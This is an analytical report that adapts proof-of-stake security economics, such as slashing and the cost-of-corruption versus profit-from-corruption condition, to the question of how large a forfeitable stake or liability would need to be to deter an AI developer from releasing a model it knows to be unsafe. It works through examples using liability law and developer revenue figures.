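# Can a forfeitable stake deter an AI developer from releasing a model it knows to be unsafe? The proof-of-stake criterion applied to AI liability

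## How proof-of-stake makes an attack cost more than it yields

Proof-of-stake is a way of running a blockchain in which the people who confirm transactions must first lock up money, which the system confiscates if they cheat in certain defined ways. Engineers who design these systems consider them economically secure when an attack would cost the attacker more than it could bring in. In principle, the same test could apply to anyone who stands to gain from breaking a rule and has something to forfeit, including a company that knows from its own tests that its AI model is dangerous and must decide whether to release it. How well the test fits that company depends on what makes it work for blockchains.

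### What a blockchain has to agree on

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep together, without a bank or other central operator. Each computer can easily check that a sender has the money and signed the payment, but agreeing on the order of payments is harder. Suppose someone with ten coins sends all ten to each of two merchants at the same time. Either payment would be valid alone, but the coins can't cover both, so the computers have to agree on which came first. They also have to keep to that decision, because a merchant who has shipped the goods loses them if the network later switches to a history without the payment. Spending the same coins twice in this way is called double-spending.

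The computers bundle transactions into blocks, each of which points back to the one before. When two blocks compete for the same place, the chain has forked and the network must choose a branch. Votes have to depend on something scarce, because nobody knows how many participants an open network has, and one person can pose as thousands. Bitcoin uses computing power, and therefore electricity, while proof-of-stake uses money. Participants called validators put down a deposit, the stake, and its size sets the weight of their vote. Ethereum, the best-known proof-of-stake blockchain, gave up Bitcoin's method on September 15, 2022. Running a validator there requires a deposit of 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its website.

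Weighting votes by deposit does not make anyone vote honestly. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained why in *On Stake* (2014), using what is known as the "nothing-at-stake" problem. Suppose a chain forks into A and B, and a validator holds 1% of the stake. Backing only chain A earns it, on average, 0.01 A-coins per block. Backing both chains earns the same 0.01 A-coins plus 0.0099 B-coins, and the extra signature costs nothing. A Bitcoin miner has to choose, because computing power spent on one branch is not available for the other. Under the simple form of proof-of-stake, every self-interested validator backs every branch, so an attacker has to outvote only the altruists.

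Buterin's remedy, Slasher, withheld a block producer's reward for 1,000 blocks. If the same producer had also made a block on a rival chain, anyone who found that block could submit it and take the reward. Later designs put the deposit itself at risk.

### Double-signing and slashing

Every vote carries a digital signature that only the holder of the validator's secret key can produce. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, an offence called double-signing, anyone who has both votes can prove it. The penalty, called slashing, is that the system expels the validator and takes some or all of its stake.

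Ethereum applies this to votes on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals that become final once validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for them. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), which describes the design behind this part of Ethereum, forbids a validator from casting two different votes for the same height in the chain, or a vote whose span encloses that of another of its votes. Neither rule depends on the state of the chain, so the two votes are enough to prove a violation. An early version let any validator submit the offending pair and, according to *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019), paid the informant 4% of the offender's deposit.

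*Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) proves that a validator following the protocol never breaks the slashing rules by accident, but real operators run outdated software and misconfigure their keys, so they can be slashed for honest mistakes. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, from the venture firm a16z crypto, identifies this as the main objection to slashing and points to a sliding scale as the answer. Ethereum uses such a scale, taking little from a validator that offends alone and far more when many offend together, because offences are probably accidental when isolated but probably not when simultaneous.

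Validators have to deposit money beforehand because a program, as *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019) explains, cannot take money from anyone's bank account. A court, by contrast, can order a wrongdoer to pay after the event and seize property if the wrongdoer refuses. The program holds the deposit and returns it to those who obey the rules.

### Why the attacker needs a third of the stake

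The most important attack here makes two conflicting histories final at once. A merchant or exchange could then act on one history while the attacker collects under the other.

Imagine 300 validators with equal stakes. A block becomes final when 200 of them, two-thirds, have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, each has 200 signatures, which makes 400 signatures from 300 validators. At least 100 validators must have signed both. In fractions of the total stake:

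$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

So the attack cannot succeed unless validators with at least a third of the stake double-sign, and double-signing identifies them. With exactly 100 double-signers, the minimum, the attacker must split the 200 honest validators into two equal groups that sign different blocks. If the split is uneven, the attacker needs more double-signers.

Computer scientists call this property accountable safety. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines it as a guarantee that whenever the protocol fails in this way, a cryptographic proof identifies at least a set number of guilty validators and, except with negligible probability, no honest ones. Earlier theory had established only that a failure implies that a third of the participants were faulty. Accountable safety adds "and you know which ones", as the *Proof of Stake FAQs*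 from Ethereum's former wiki puts it, so the guilty validators can be punished.

### Cost of corruption and profit from corruption

Knowing who attacked lets the system impose a loss. Whether the loss is large enough is a separate matter, and *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* accordingly asks for an economic argument alongside the computer-science one. The version that matters here comes from Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*. They work at EigenLabs, the company behind a system called EigenLayer that lets validators pledge the same stake to several services. They define two quantities:

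- **Cost of corruption** is the least that any adversary must lose in order to carry out any successful attack.
- **Profit from corruption** is the most that an adversary can extract by attacking successfully.

A blockchain is then "cryptoeconomically safe" if

$$\text{cost of corruption} > \text{profit from corruption}$$

The condition requires the least an attack could cost to exceed the most it could earn, so if it holds, it holds even for the cheapest attack and the luckiest attacker. Cost includes bribes as well as confiscated stakes. Profit includes rewards from the protocol, money drained from applications that run on the blockchain, and winnings from bets in outside markets that the currency will fall.

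Deb and colleagues prefer this approach to two older ones. The first assumes that a fixed share of validators is honest and examines what the rest can do, but ignores money. The second examines whether each validator would follow the rules if all the others did, but leaves out an outsider with a budget for bribes. Their own model needs no honest validators. All of them could be bribed, and the condition for security concerns the price. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024) draws the same contrast with systems that trust a majority to behave, and sets a stricter standard, under which security is robust when the cost is much greater than any potential profit.

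The price follows from a validator's options. Let each of $N$ validators have a stake $S$, and let an outsider offer a bribe for double-signing. A validator that refuses keeps $S$ even if the attack succeeds, because it signed nothing contradictory. A validator that accepts loses $S$ and has only the bribe. No sensible validator accepts less than $S$, and the attacker needs a third of them, so

$$\text{cost of corruption} = \frac{N}{3} \times S = \frac{1}{3} S_{\text{tot}}$$

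where $S_{\text{tot}}$ is the total stake. Without slashing, Deb and colleagues put the cost at close to zero, even where an attack would ruin the currency that all the validators hold.

If each of the 300 validators has a stake of $1 million, the 100 needed for the attack forfeit $100 million. The attacker bears that loss whether they own the 100 stakes or have to compensate the people who do. An attack that yields $80 million therefore loses the attacker $20 million, while one that yields $130 million makes a profit of $30 million. The stakes deter any attack worth less than $100 million if the attacker is motivated by money.

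In practice nobody knows the yield exactly. Suppose analysts estimate that it is between $30 million and $90 million. The condition holds, because the $100 million cost of an attack is more than the top of that range. If they raise the top to $120 million, the condition fails, even though an attack would still lose money at most yields in that range. A failed condition therefore means only that analysts can't rule out a profitable attack.

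The choice of upper bound therefore matters. In June 2023 Ethereum's validators had staked about $33 billion, so an attack would have cost about $11 billion. Ethereum would look very insecure if the bound were the total value of assets on the blockchain, about $410 billion. But an attacker can't simply empty other people's accounts, and Deb and colleagues derive much tighter bounds on what an attack could yield.

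### What the condition leaves out

A cost of $100 million will not deter everyone. A hostile government or the backers of a rival currency might pay that much to destroy a blockchain. Deb and colleagues say that an attacker may act out of malice, in which case their condition offers no protection. Some motives are hard to classify. The guide *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes attacks whose likely aim is to disrupt the network, unless the attacker has also bet on a fall in the price of ether. Such a bet can make sabotage profitable. The gain counts as profit from corruption by definition, but the designer of a blockchain cannot see how large it is.

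The one-third figure also applies only to attacks that rewrite or split the history. Validators with a third of the stake can stop new blocks from becoming final by not voting, which leaves no contradictory signatures. Ethereum responds by gradually reducing the stakes of absent validators until the others hold two-thirds of the remaining stake. Deb and colleagues leave these attacks out of their calculation.

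Existing systems usually destroy the stakes they confiscate, which punishes the attacker but doesn't compensate the victims. If an attacker with some private motive cheats an exchange out of $60 million and forfeits $100 million, the exchange is still $60 million short. Deb and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, *strong cryptoeconomic safety*, under which no honest user loses any money.

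To reach it, their mechanism turns part of each stake into insurance. Users who must act before they can be sure a payment is permanent, such as exchanges, bid for cover in an auction. If validators double-sign, a fixed share of their stakes goes to the insured users and the system destroys the rest. With a share of 80% in the 300-validator example, up to $80 million of cover would be available, and the exchange could have insured its $60 million in full. The system has to destroy something, because otherwise an attacker could buy all the cover and pay the penalty to itself. Users must also buy their cover well in advance, so that the attack cannot erase the purchase.

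The promise to honest users covers only those who insure themselves or wait. For small users who do neither, Deb and colleagues rely on deterrence, making the destroyed portion of the stake larger than anything an attacker could gain from those users.

### Putting an AI developer in the validator's place

An AI developer resembles a validator in that it can profit from an action that endangers others. Here, that action is releasing a *known-unsafe model*, meaning a model that the developer's own evidence, at the time of release, shows to have a serious hazard above the applicable limit. The limit might come from a law, a licence or the developer's published safety policy. The release corresponds to the attack, and whatever the developer can actually be made to forfeit corresponds to the stake.

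An AI developer's stake could take the form of liability for damage, fines or money set aside beforehand. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Money set aside beforehand is closer to a validator's deposit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors in such a bond put up cash, which a separate legal entity holds as collateral. Like a validator's stake, the cash is there before any disaster, but it belongs to the investors. The developer is exposed to the risk mainly through the price it pays them to carry it.

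One advantage of liability over ordinary slashing is that damages go to the people harmed. In that respect, liability aims at the stronger standard of safety, but it meets that standard only while the developer can pay. An article in Lawfare points out that a firm's ability to pay effectively caps its liability.

The comparison comes down to four parts.

| | In proof-of-stake | For an AI developer |
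|---|---|---|
| Gain | What an attacker can extract, chiefly by double-spending | What the developer earns by releasing now, beyond what it would earn by repairing the model first or withholding it |
| Size of the stake | One third of all deposits | Damages, fines and any bond, up to what the developer can really lose |
| Attribution | Two contradictory signatures from one key | Evidence of what caused the harm, or of what the developer knew at release |
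| Collection | Software confiscates money it already holds | A court or regulator orders payment, unless someone already holds the money |

Research on blockchains and research on AI liability have mostly developed separately. For example, Buterin (2025), writing in *d/acc* eleven years after he proposed Slasher, considered whether the law should hold users, deployers or developers of AI liable for the damage it does. He worried that users may be too poor to pay for a catastrophe and wanted liability to reach someone with the resources to take precautions, but he did not suggest that anyone post a stake.

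Proposals that combine staking with AI liability usually apply the stake to the conduct of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their owners. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would have agents post cryptocurrency as collateral for damage, in addition to insurance and the liability of a human sponsor. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) would penalize the agents' owners, who could lose their collateral and the right to deploy new agents.

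*AgentCity* (2026) comes nearest to the arithmetic of proof-of-stake. It combines the chance of detection, the size of the stake and the share lost to slashing into a single figure for deterrence. That figure is about ten cents in the prototype, too little to deter anyone, and at least $100,000 under the paper's "moderate" settings. Those settings require an agent to lock up $376,259 for one high-risk task, so only operators with cheap capital could afford to take part. An honest agent gets the money back but still bears the cost of having it locked up. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that when this cost is high, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat, although it never widens the range of conditions in which an agent does cheat.

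*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) goes further, sketching a scheme that puts the developer's own money at risk. A community votes on how a developer should train a model, and the developer loses its stake if it fails to submit proof that it complied. According to the paper, methods for proving how a developer trained a model fall far short of what the most advanced models would require. Even with better methods, the developer would lose its stake only for failing to prove that it had trained the model as required. It could train the model exactly as the community had voted, discover in testing that it was dangerous, release it anyway, and keep its stake.

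## The inequality applied to a developer's decision to release

A stake deters an unsafe release only to the extent that the developer expects to lose it by releasing the model. A validator that double-signs can count on losing its deposit, but under ordinary liability law a developer loses its stake only if the model does harm, someone traces the harm to the developer, and a court collects, which usually takes years. A developer with a one-in-forty chance of paying a $10 billion penalty could reasonably treat it as a cost of $250 million.

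### The developer's condition

Suppose a developer has a model it knows to be unsafe and can either release it now or repair it first. Let $G$ be the gain from early release, which is how much more the developer would earn by releasing now than by repairing first, net of the repair cost. Let $S$ be the stake. Let $q_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $q_{\text{repaired}}$ be the discounted forfeiture probabilities of the two versions. Each is the chance that the developer loses its stake by releasing that version, scaled down if the loss would come years later.

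Releasing now brings in $G$ more than repairing first. It also raises the expected penalty from $S \times q_{\text{repaired}}$ to $S \times q_{\text{unsafe}}$. A developer that cares only about expected profit therefore repairs the model if

$$S \times (q_{\text{unsafe}} - q_{\text{repaired}}) > G$$

The blockchain condition, $S > G$, is the special case in which a double-signing validator almost certainly loses its stake and an honest validator almost certainly keeps it.

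Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If a regulator took every developer's stake whenever any AI system caused a disaster, both probabilities would rise together and no developer would have a better reason to repair its model. When a model can't be repaired, the alternative is to withhold it, which carries no risk of forfeiture, but $G$ is then the whole profit from the model.

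The legal scholar Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, derived the same formula when considering how much a court should award for an accidental death. Suppose the community expects people to spend $100 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a child's death by 0.0001. Cooter divides $100 by 0.0001 to get liability of $1 million. At that level, a self-interested person will spend up to $100 on the precaution. In the developer's case, $G$ replaces the $100, and the difference between the two forfeiture probabilities replaces the 0.0001.

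### A stake that depends on harm

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose early release is worth $2 billion and the unsafe model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a court attributes the harm to the developer, and then an 80% chance that the court collects. The money changes hands five years after release. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in five years costs the developer about 62 cents today. So

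$$q_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 \times \frac{1}{1.1^5} \approx 0.0248$$

If the repaired model carries no risk, the stake must exceed $2 billion divided by this figure, or about $80.5 billion. The table adds the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | The stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| The developer loses the stake at once and for certain | $2 billion |
| It loses the stake only if harm occurs (10%) | $20 billion |
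| A court must also attribute the harm to it (50%) | $40 billion |
| The court must also succeed in collecting (80%) | $50 billion |
| Payment comes five years after release | $80.5 billion |
| The repaired model keeps a tenth of the risk | $89.5 billion |

The chance of harm has the largest proportional effect, multiplying the required stake by ten. The delay adds about $30 billion, but this increase is avoidable. Requiring the developer to deposit $50 billion at the outset would deter just as well if the deposit earned 10% a year and could be forfeited along with its earnings, because it would be worth $80.5 billion by the fifth year.

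Repairs are rarely perfect, so the last row assumes that some risk remains. If the repaired model keeps a tenth of the original risk, the developer can still lose its stake after making the repair, so the penalty has to be larger to make the repair worthwhile. If the repair removes only half of the risk, the figure rises to $161 billion.

The required stake also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a developer pays for harm however careful it was, but under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If repairing the model counts as proper care, $q_{\text{repaired}}$ falls to zero even though the repaired model can still do harm, and the required stake drops back to $80.5 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) attributes this advantage of negligence to a stronger incentive, since proper care removes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability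 it only makes liability less likely.

The advantage can disappear in court, because a careless injurer can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. In the example, a tenth of the risk would have remained after the repair. If the developer can show which accidents belong to that tenth, it pays only for the others, and the required stake rises back to $89.5 billion, the same as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find the same equivalence in their own model for injurers who might never face a claim.

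### A stake that depends on the release itself

All these figures assume a harm trigger, a rule that takes the stake only after harm has occurred and a court has attributed it to the developer. The alternative is a conduct trigger, which takes the stake for releasing a model in breach of a stated safety limit, whether or not harm follows. Suppose that a regulator has a 60% chance of detecting and proving the breach and a 90% chance of collecting, and that this takes one year. Then

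$$q_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.60 \times 0.90 \times \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.491$$

and a stake of about $4.1 billion is enough, roughly a twentieth of what the harm trigger required. A factor of ten comes from dropping the chance of harm, and the remaining factor of two from the shorter delay and the better odds of proof and collection.

The comparison doesn't depend much on the 60% figure, which a sceptic might find generous given how hard it can be to prove what a developer knew. With the same delay and the same odds of collection, the conduct trigger remains the stronger deterrent as long as the regulator catches more than about 3% of breaches.

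Wrongful findings of breach are a more serious worry, because a conduct trigger can take money from a developer whose model has hurt nobody. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, observes that if a firm can be certain of avoiding the penalty by obeying the rule, the law can in theory raise the penalty to infinity without deterring anything it wants to allow. But if obedient firms face some chance of punishment, every increase in the penalty raises their expected loss too. Suppose the regulator wrongly finds a breach in 5% of compliant releases. The required stake rises only slightly, to about $4.4 billion, but every compliant release now carries an expected loss of about $180 million, and some developers would keep good models off the market to avoid it. The harm trigger has a similar cost, since with a stake of $89.5 billion, a developer that releases the repaired model expects to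 lose about $220 million.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, post collateral before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the collateral for deploying without independent safety certification. Tan prefers this conduct trigger and rejects one tied to an existential disaster, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. In the inequality, the chance of collection would then be zero, so no stake would be large enough to deter release.

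Tan calculates that the collateral should be $2D$, where $D$ is the loss that a global catastrophe would impose on each of two competing players, and concedes that nobody could post such a sum. This seems to be more than the proposal needs. Tan's equation multiplies the collateral by the probability that the AGI is misaligned, as if the developer lost it only in that case, but under Tan's rule the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, the collateral needs to equal only the *expected* loss to the two players. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, that is $0.2D$, a tenth of Tan's figure, though still enormous if $D$ stands for global ruin.

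In a post for the research institute LawAI, the law professor Gabriel Weil favours something between the two triggers. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in "near miss" cases, where a model does limited damage of a kind associated with a much larger risk. If a near miss is three times as likely as the disaster and the other odds stay the same, the required stake falls from $80.5 billion to about $27 billion. Weil acknowledges that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. It would also need a change in the law, because current rules require provable negligence and greatly limit punitive damages, as Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the broader argument.

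### Likelier penalties or larger ones

On paper, a regulator could reach the same expected penalty by making forfeiture more likely or by making the stake larger. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, worked out when the two are interchangeable. Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. People offend if they expect more utility from the offence than from using their time and resources in some other way. If $p$ is the probability of conviction, $f$ the punishment in money, $Y$ the income from the offence and $U$ the utility of money to the offender, then the expected utility of offending is

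$$p \, U(Y - f) + (1 - p) \, U(Y)$$

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is money, and the expression reduces to $Y - pf$. Only the product $pf$ matters, so a certain fine of $100 deters as well as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker concludes that the cheapest policy when offenders are risk-neutral is to make conviction extremely rare and punishment extremely heavy. Becker suggests that the same reasoning may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them severely.

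That policy fails if the offender can't pay. Shavell gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Suppose the developer in the example could lose $60 billion at most. Under the harm trigger, its expected loss would be at most about $1.5 billion, so it would release the model for a gain of $2 billion, and raising the penalty from $80 billion to $800 billion would not change its decision. Raising the chance of attribution from 50% to 68% would make the $60 billion just enough to deter release.

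Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish escaping liability from being unable to pay. A chance of escape reduces every expected penalty in proportion, and a larger penalty can offset it. Insolvency caps the penalty, and beyond the cap only a higher probability of the penalty adds deterrence. In the developer's inequality, escape lowers the $q$ terms while insolvency caps $S$. This report considers later how high the cap is for actual developers, but its existence is reason enough to prefer a likely penalty to a ruinous one.

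Courts and governments may also be less likely to impose very heavy penalties. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe. A government might well hesitate to take $80 billion from a company that employs thousands of people and supplies government agencies. If the developer foresees this, $q_{\text{unsafe}}$ is already lower on the day of release.

### Stopping a release or putting a price on it

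So far the penalty's purpose has been to make an unsafe release unprofitable. In much of the economics of liability, the penalty is instead meant to make the injurer bear the expected harm, and the injurer then decides whether to act. Cooter calls the result a "liability right", under which a company may, for instance, create a nuisance if it compensates the neighbours. But if the law forbids the act outright, the penalty should leave the offender worse off than if it had obeyed. Cooter concludes that the baseline for the penalty is the injurer's gain when an act is forbidden and the victim's loss when it is priced.

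The best-known formula for damages serves the pricing aim. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual rule divides the harm by the probability of being held liable. Craswell illustrates it with a firm that has a 1% risk of a toxic leak costing $6 million and could change its operations so that a leak would cost only $5 million. The change is worth $10,000 to society. But if the firm has only a 25% chance of being held liable, the change saves it $2,500 in expected damages, and it won't spend more than that. Multiplying damages by four raises the firm's expected saving to $10,000.

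*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the multiplier to agreed damages in AI contracts and notes that some legal systems enforce such damages only up to a certain multiple of the actual loss. If the customer has a 50% chance of proving fault, a cap below twice the loss makes the damages too low to deter.

Stopping and pricing can lead to opposite decisions. If the same developer would gain $2 billion from release, and the model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. For simplicity, this example ignores the delay. The developer has a 40% chance of being held liable and made to pay, so the multiplier is 2.5 and the court should award $25 billion. The expected penalty is then 10% × 40% × $25 billion = $1 billion, which equals the expected harm, as intended. The developer releases the model, with an expected net gain of $1 billion. To stop the release,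 the award would have to exceed $50 billion.

Whether the developer *should* be stopped depends on the harm. If money can make the victims whole and the $2 billion reflects real benefits to customers, the release does more good than damage, and pricing gives the better result. Cooter's reason for preferring a prohibition is that some losses have no price. Parents who lose a child, for example, can't name a sum that would make up for the loss. Whoever sets a safety limit on a serious hazard has made the same judgment and decided that developers may not pay to cross it, so the penalty should be large enough to stop them.

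When the potential harm is larger, a penalty that prices in the harm must be higher than one that only deters the release. If the model could do $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, and a penalty that reflected it would be five times what is needed to outweigh the gain. Tan's collateral is a price in this sense because it is meant to make the developer face the whole loss to both players, which is one reason it is so large.

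A stake can deter even if it is much smaller than the harm, because the size of the harm doesn't appear in the developer's inequality. Under the conduct trigger, a $4.1 billion stake deters the release of a model that could do $10 billion or $100 billion of damage, provided the gain is still $2 billion. Shavell proves a related result for negligence. Injurers can take proper care even when their assets are less than the harm they could cause, at asset levels where they would take too little care under strict liability. Very poor injurers take too little care under either rule. Craswell notes that the multiplier is almost never necessary for ideal deterrence, and in some cases the right penalty is smaller than the harm.

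A small stake can't replace compensation, though. If the developer released the model anyway and it did $100 billion of damage, a forfeited stake of $4.1 billion would cover about 4% of the loss.

### Managers, beliefs and motives

According to Cooter, a penalty larger than the gain prevents intentional wrongdoing if courts make no errors and the people concerned are rational, informed and solvent. Cooter calls these ideal conditions unrealistic. The worked example also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and that its managers want what is best for the company.

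A developer that dislikes risk is easier to deter. If we again ignore the delay, the harm trigger requires a stake of $50 billion. The required stake falls to about $40 billion if the company is worth $100 billion and has logarithmic utility, meaning that it judges gains and losses in proportion to its wealth, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it would please. Becker shows that the effect is reversed for people who like risk, so making a penalty more likely deters them more than making it proportionally larger. In the studies of seven serious crimes that Becker cites, the probability of punishment usually had the stronger effect, which suggests that offenders on balance like risk. But evidence about offenders such as burglars and robbers tells us little about corporate boards.

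For a company, the harder problem is that the people who decide on the release don't own the stake. Suppose a chief executive expects to make $20 million from an early release and would lose $100 million in shares and future pay if the company forfeited its stake. Under the harm trigger, with its discounted probability of 2.5%, the expected personal loss is about $2.5 million, so the executive gains by releasing the model however large the company's stake is. Under the conduct trigger, the expected loss is about $49 million, and the executive has good reason to wait. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar objection, that punitive damages against companies often fall on shareholders and customers without adding to the punishment of the employees at fault. The five-year delay weakens the deterrent further, because the executive may have sold the shares and left by then.

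Managers may also misjudge the odds. Craswell points out that deterrence depends on the probability the firm believes, not the true one. A developer can have test results that put a model over the limit and still convince itself that nothing will go wrong. If it puts the chance of harm at 2% when the true figure is 10%, the stake needed under the harm trigger rises fivefold, to about $403 billion. This mistake doesn't affect the stake needed under the conduct trigger, which doesn't depend on the chance of harm. The developer may instead be too confident of escaping detection. If it believes the regulator has a 30% chance of catching it when the true figure is 60%, the stake needed under the conduct trigger doubles, to about $8.1 billion. Correcting for this error still takes a far smaller increase in the stake than correcting for optimism about harm. A regulator can also correct beliefs about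 detection by catching violators, but it can't demonstrate the risk of a catastrophe in the same way.

Some developers may release a dangerous model out of conviction. Becker's formula covers such cases because the income from an offence may be "psychic" as well as monetary. Anything the developer values about releasing first, including a belief that it is protecting the world, adds to $G$.

Tan's model shows how competition can stop the fear of a catastrophe from deterring release, even when the developer's own people would suffer too. Two players race for a prize that only the first can win, and a misaligned AGI would ruin both of them, whoever builds it. If a player expects its rival to deploy an equally risky system, holding back gives it no protection, so the size of the disaster has no effect on its choice between leading and following. This result depends heavily on the assumption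 that the rival will go ahead regardless. If each player could rely on the other to wait, both would be safer waiting.

If each player also believes its own system is safer, fear of the disaster gives it a reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to the cost of the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, and puts the cost of the disaster at $1 trillion, the premium is $100 billion. Adding that to the $2 billion of ordinary gain raises the stake needed under the conduct trigger from $4.1 billion to about $208 billion.

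The premium depends on how likely the rival is to release first while the developer is making repairs. If the chance is 10%, the premium falls to $10 billion and the required stake to about $24 billion. Even so, the developer's estimate of its rival matters more than the revenue at stake, and Tan accepts that a developer facing total defeat might consider it rational to forfeit the stake in exchange for dominance. A regulator can reasonably estimate the revenue from an early release but has no comparable way to measure how dangerous a developer believes its competitors to be. A developer seeking permission to release also has good reason to exaggerate that danger.

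## What a developer gains by releasing an unsafe model early

The worked example assumed a gain of $2 billion, and the required stake rises and falls with that figure. Analysts of proof-of-stake have similar difficulty estimating an attacker's profit. Their crudest estimate runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have narrowed it by asking which part of that money an attacker could take.

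### How analysts bound an attacker's profit

The loosest bound on an attacker's gain is the value of everything on the blockchain, the $410 billion that made Ethereum look insecure in 2023. But the full software checks every transfer, so it would reject a false one that an attacker wrote into a block. Double-spending requires no false transfer, however, so Deb and colleagues call it an error to conclude that an attacker can gain nothing and that the size of the stake is irrelevant.

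Timing gives a tighter bound. If a conflicting history appears long after the original, people can tell which came first and keep to it. They can be confused only during a *reversion period*, $T_{\text{rev}}$, after a block becomes final. The stake therefore has to cover only the busiest such period:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} S_{\text{tot}} > \max_{t} \sum_{tx \,\in\, [t,\; t + T_{\text{rev}})} v(tx)$$

where $v(tx)$ is the value of a transaction. This can still be too high, since the same coins may change hands many times in one period.

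Most of those transactions are harmless to reverse, because only transactions with a step outside the blockchain expose anyone to loss. If two people swap tokens on the blockchain, a reversal undoes both halves. But an exchange that has wired dollars to a customer can't undo the wire, and a bridge that has issued coins on another blockchain has a similar problem.

Even these are safe if the exchange waits until the reversion period has passed before it sends the dollars. By then everyone has settled on the history that contains the customer's deposit. A bridge has to wait somewhat longer, because an attacker might temporarily keep evidence of the conflicting history off the receiving blockchain. If every exchange and bridge waited this long, an attacker would gain nothing from double-spending.

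Take the blockchain with 300 validators, where an attack costs $100 million, and suppose it has the following traffic.

| What analysts count | Most an attacker could gain | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| All assets on the blockchain | $2 billion | No |
| Transactions in the busiest reversion period | $600 million | No |
| Those with a step outside the blockchain | $150 million | No |
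| Those where the exchange or bridge doesn't wait | $40 million | Yes |

The stake is the same in every row. The last row is the hardest to calculate, because outsiders can't see how soon an exchange pays its customers. Deb and colleagues' insurance auction would supply the figure, since an exchange that pays early has good reason to insure the amount.

Ethereum's stake has since grown much faster than its assets. Validators had staked 43.8 million ether by the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). At the November 10 price of $2,069.95, from EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026), that stake is worth about $91 billion, so an attack would cost about $30 billion. The stake was 35.9% of all ether, so the whole supply is worth about $253 billion. Ethereum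 also holds $175 billion in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to ordinary currencies, and $17 billion in tokenized assets such as funds, according to The Block's *Ethereum's tokenized RWA market jumps more than 300% year over year*. Leaving out other tokens, these assets total about $445 billion. That is five times the stake, down from about twelve times in 2023.

A narrower measure covers only the assets in lending, trading and similar programs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum DeFi TVL Reached $43.997 Billion in Oct. 31 Snapshot* (2026) put these at $44 billion. Ethereum would fail the condition on either measure, but neither includes the payments that exchanges and bridges make too early.

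### Sales in the months gained

A developer's total revenue is easy to look up, but it is much too large to use as the gain from releasing an unsafe model early. The gain is only how much better off the developer is by releasing now than by repairing the model first. The total value on a blockchain overstates the gain from an attack in the same way.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts before it listed its shares in 2026, and these allow a rough estimate of what a hypothetical delay would cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third. If Anthropic had delayed a new model by three months, customers would have kept paying for older models, so it would not have lost the full $17 billion. If the delay had held sales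 at the second-quarter level, Anthropic would have lost $5.4 billion in revenue, or $1.8 billion a month.

Some of that growth would probably have happened without a new model, and only part of the extra sales is profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The margin on extra sales may be higher, since the developer has already paid to train the model. The gain is the number of months, times $1.8 billion, times the share of growth that depends on the new model, times the profit on each extra dollar of sales.

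| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Share of growth that depends on the new model | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Profit on each extra dollar of sales | 15 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Gain from early release | $68 million | $1.1 billion | $6.5 billion |

The $1.8 billion and the 15 cents come from the accounts, but the other inputs are guesses, so the estimates span a hundredfold range. The estimates also leave out the cost of the repair, which the developer saves by releasing early.

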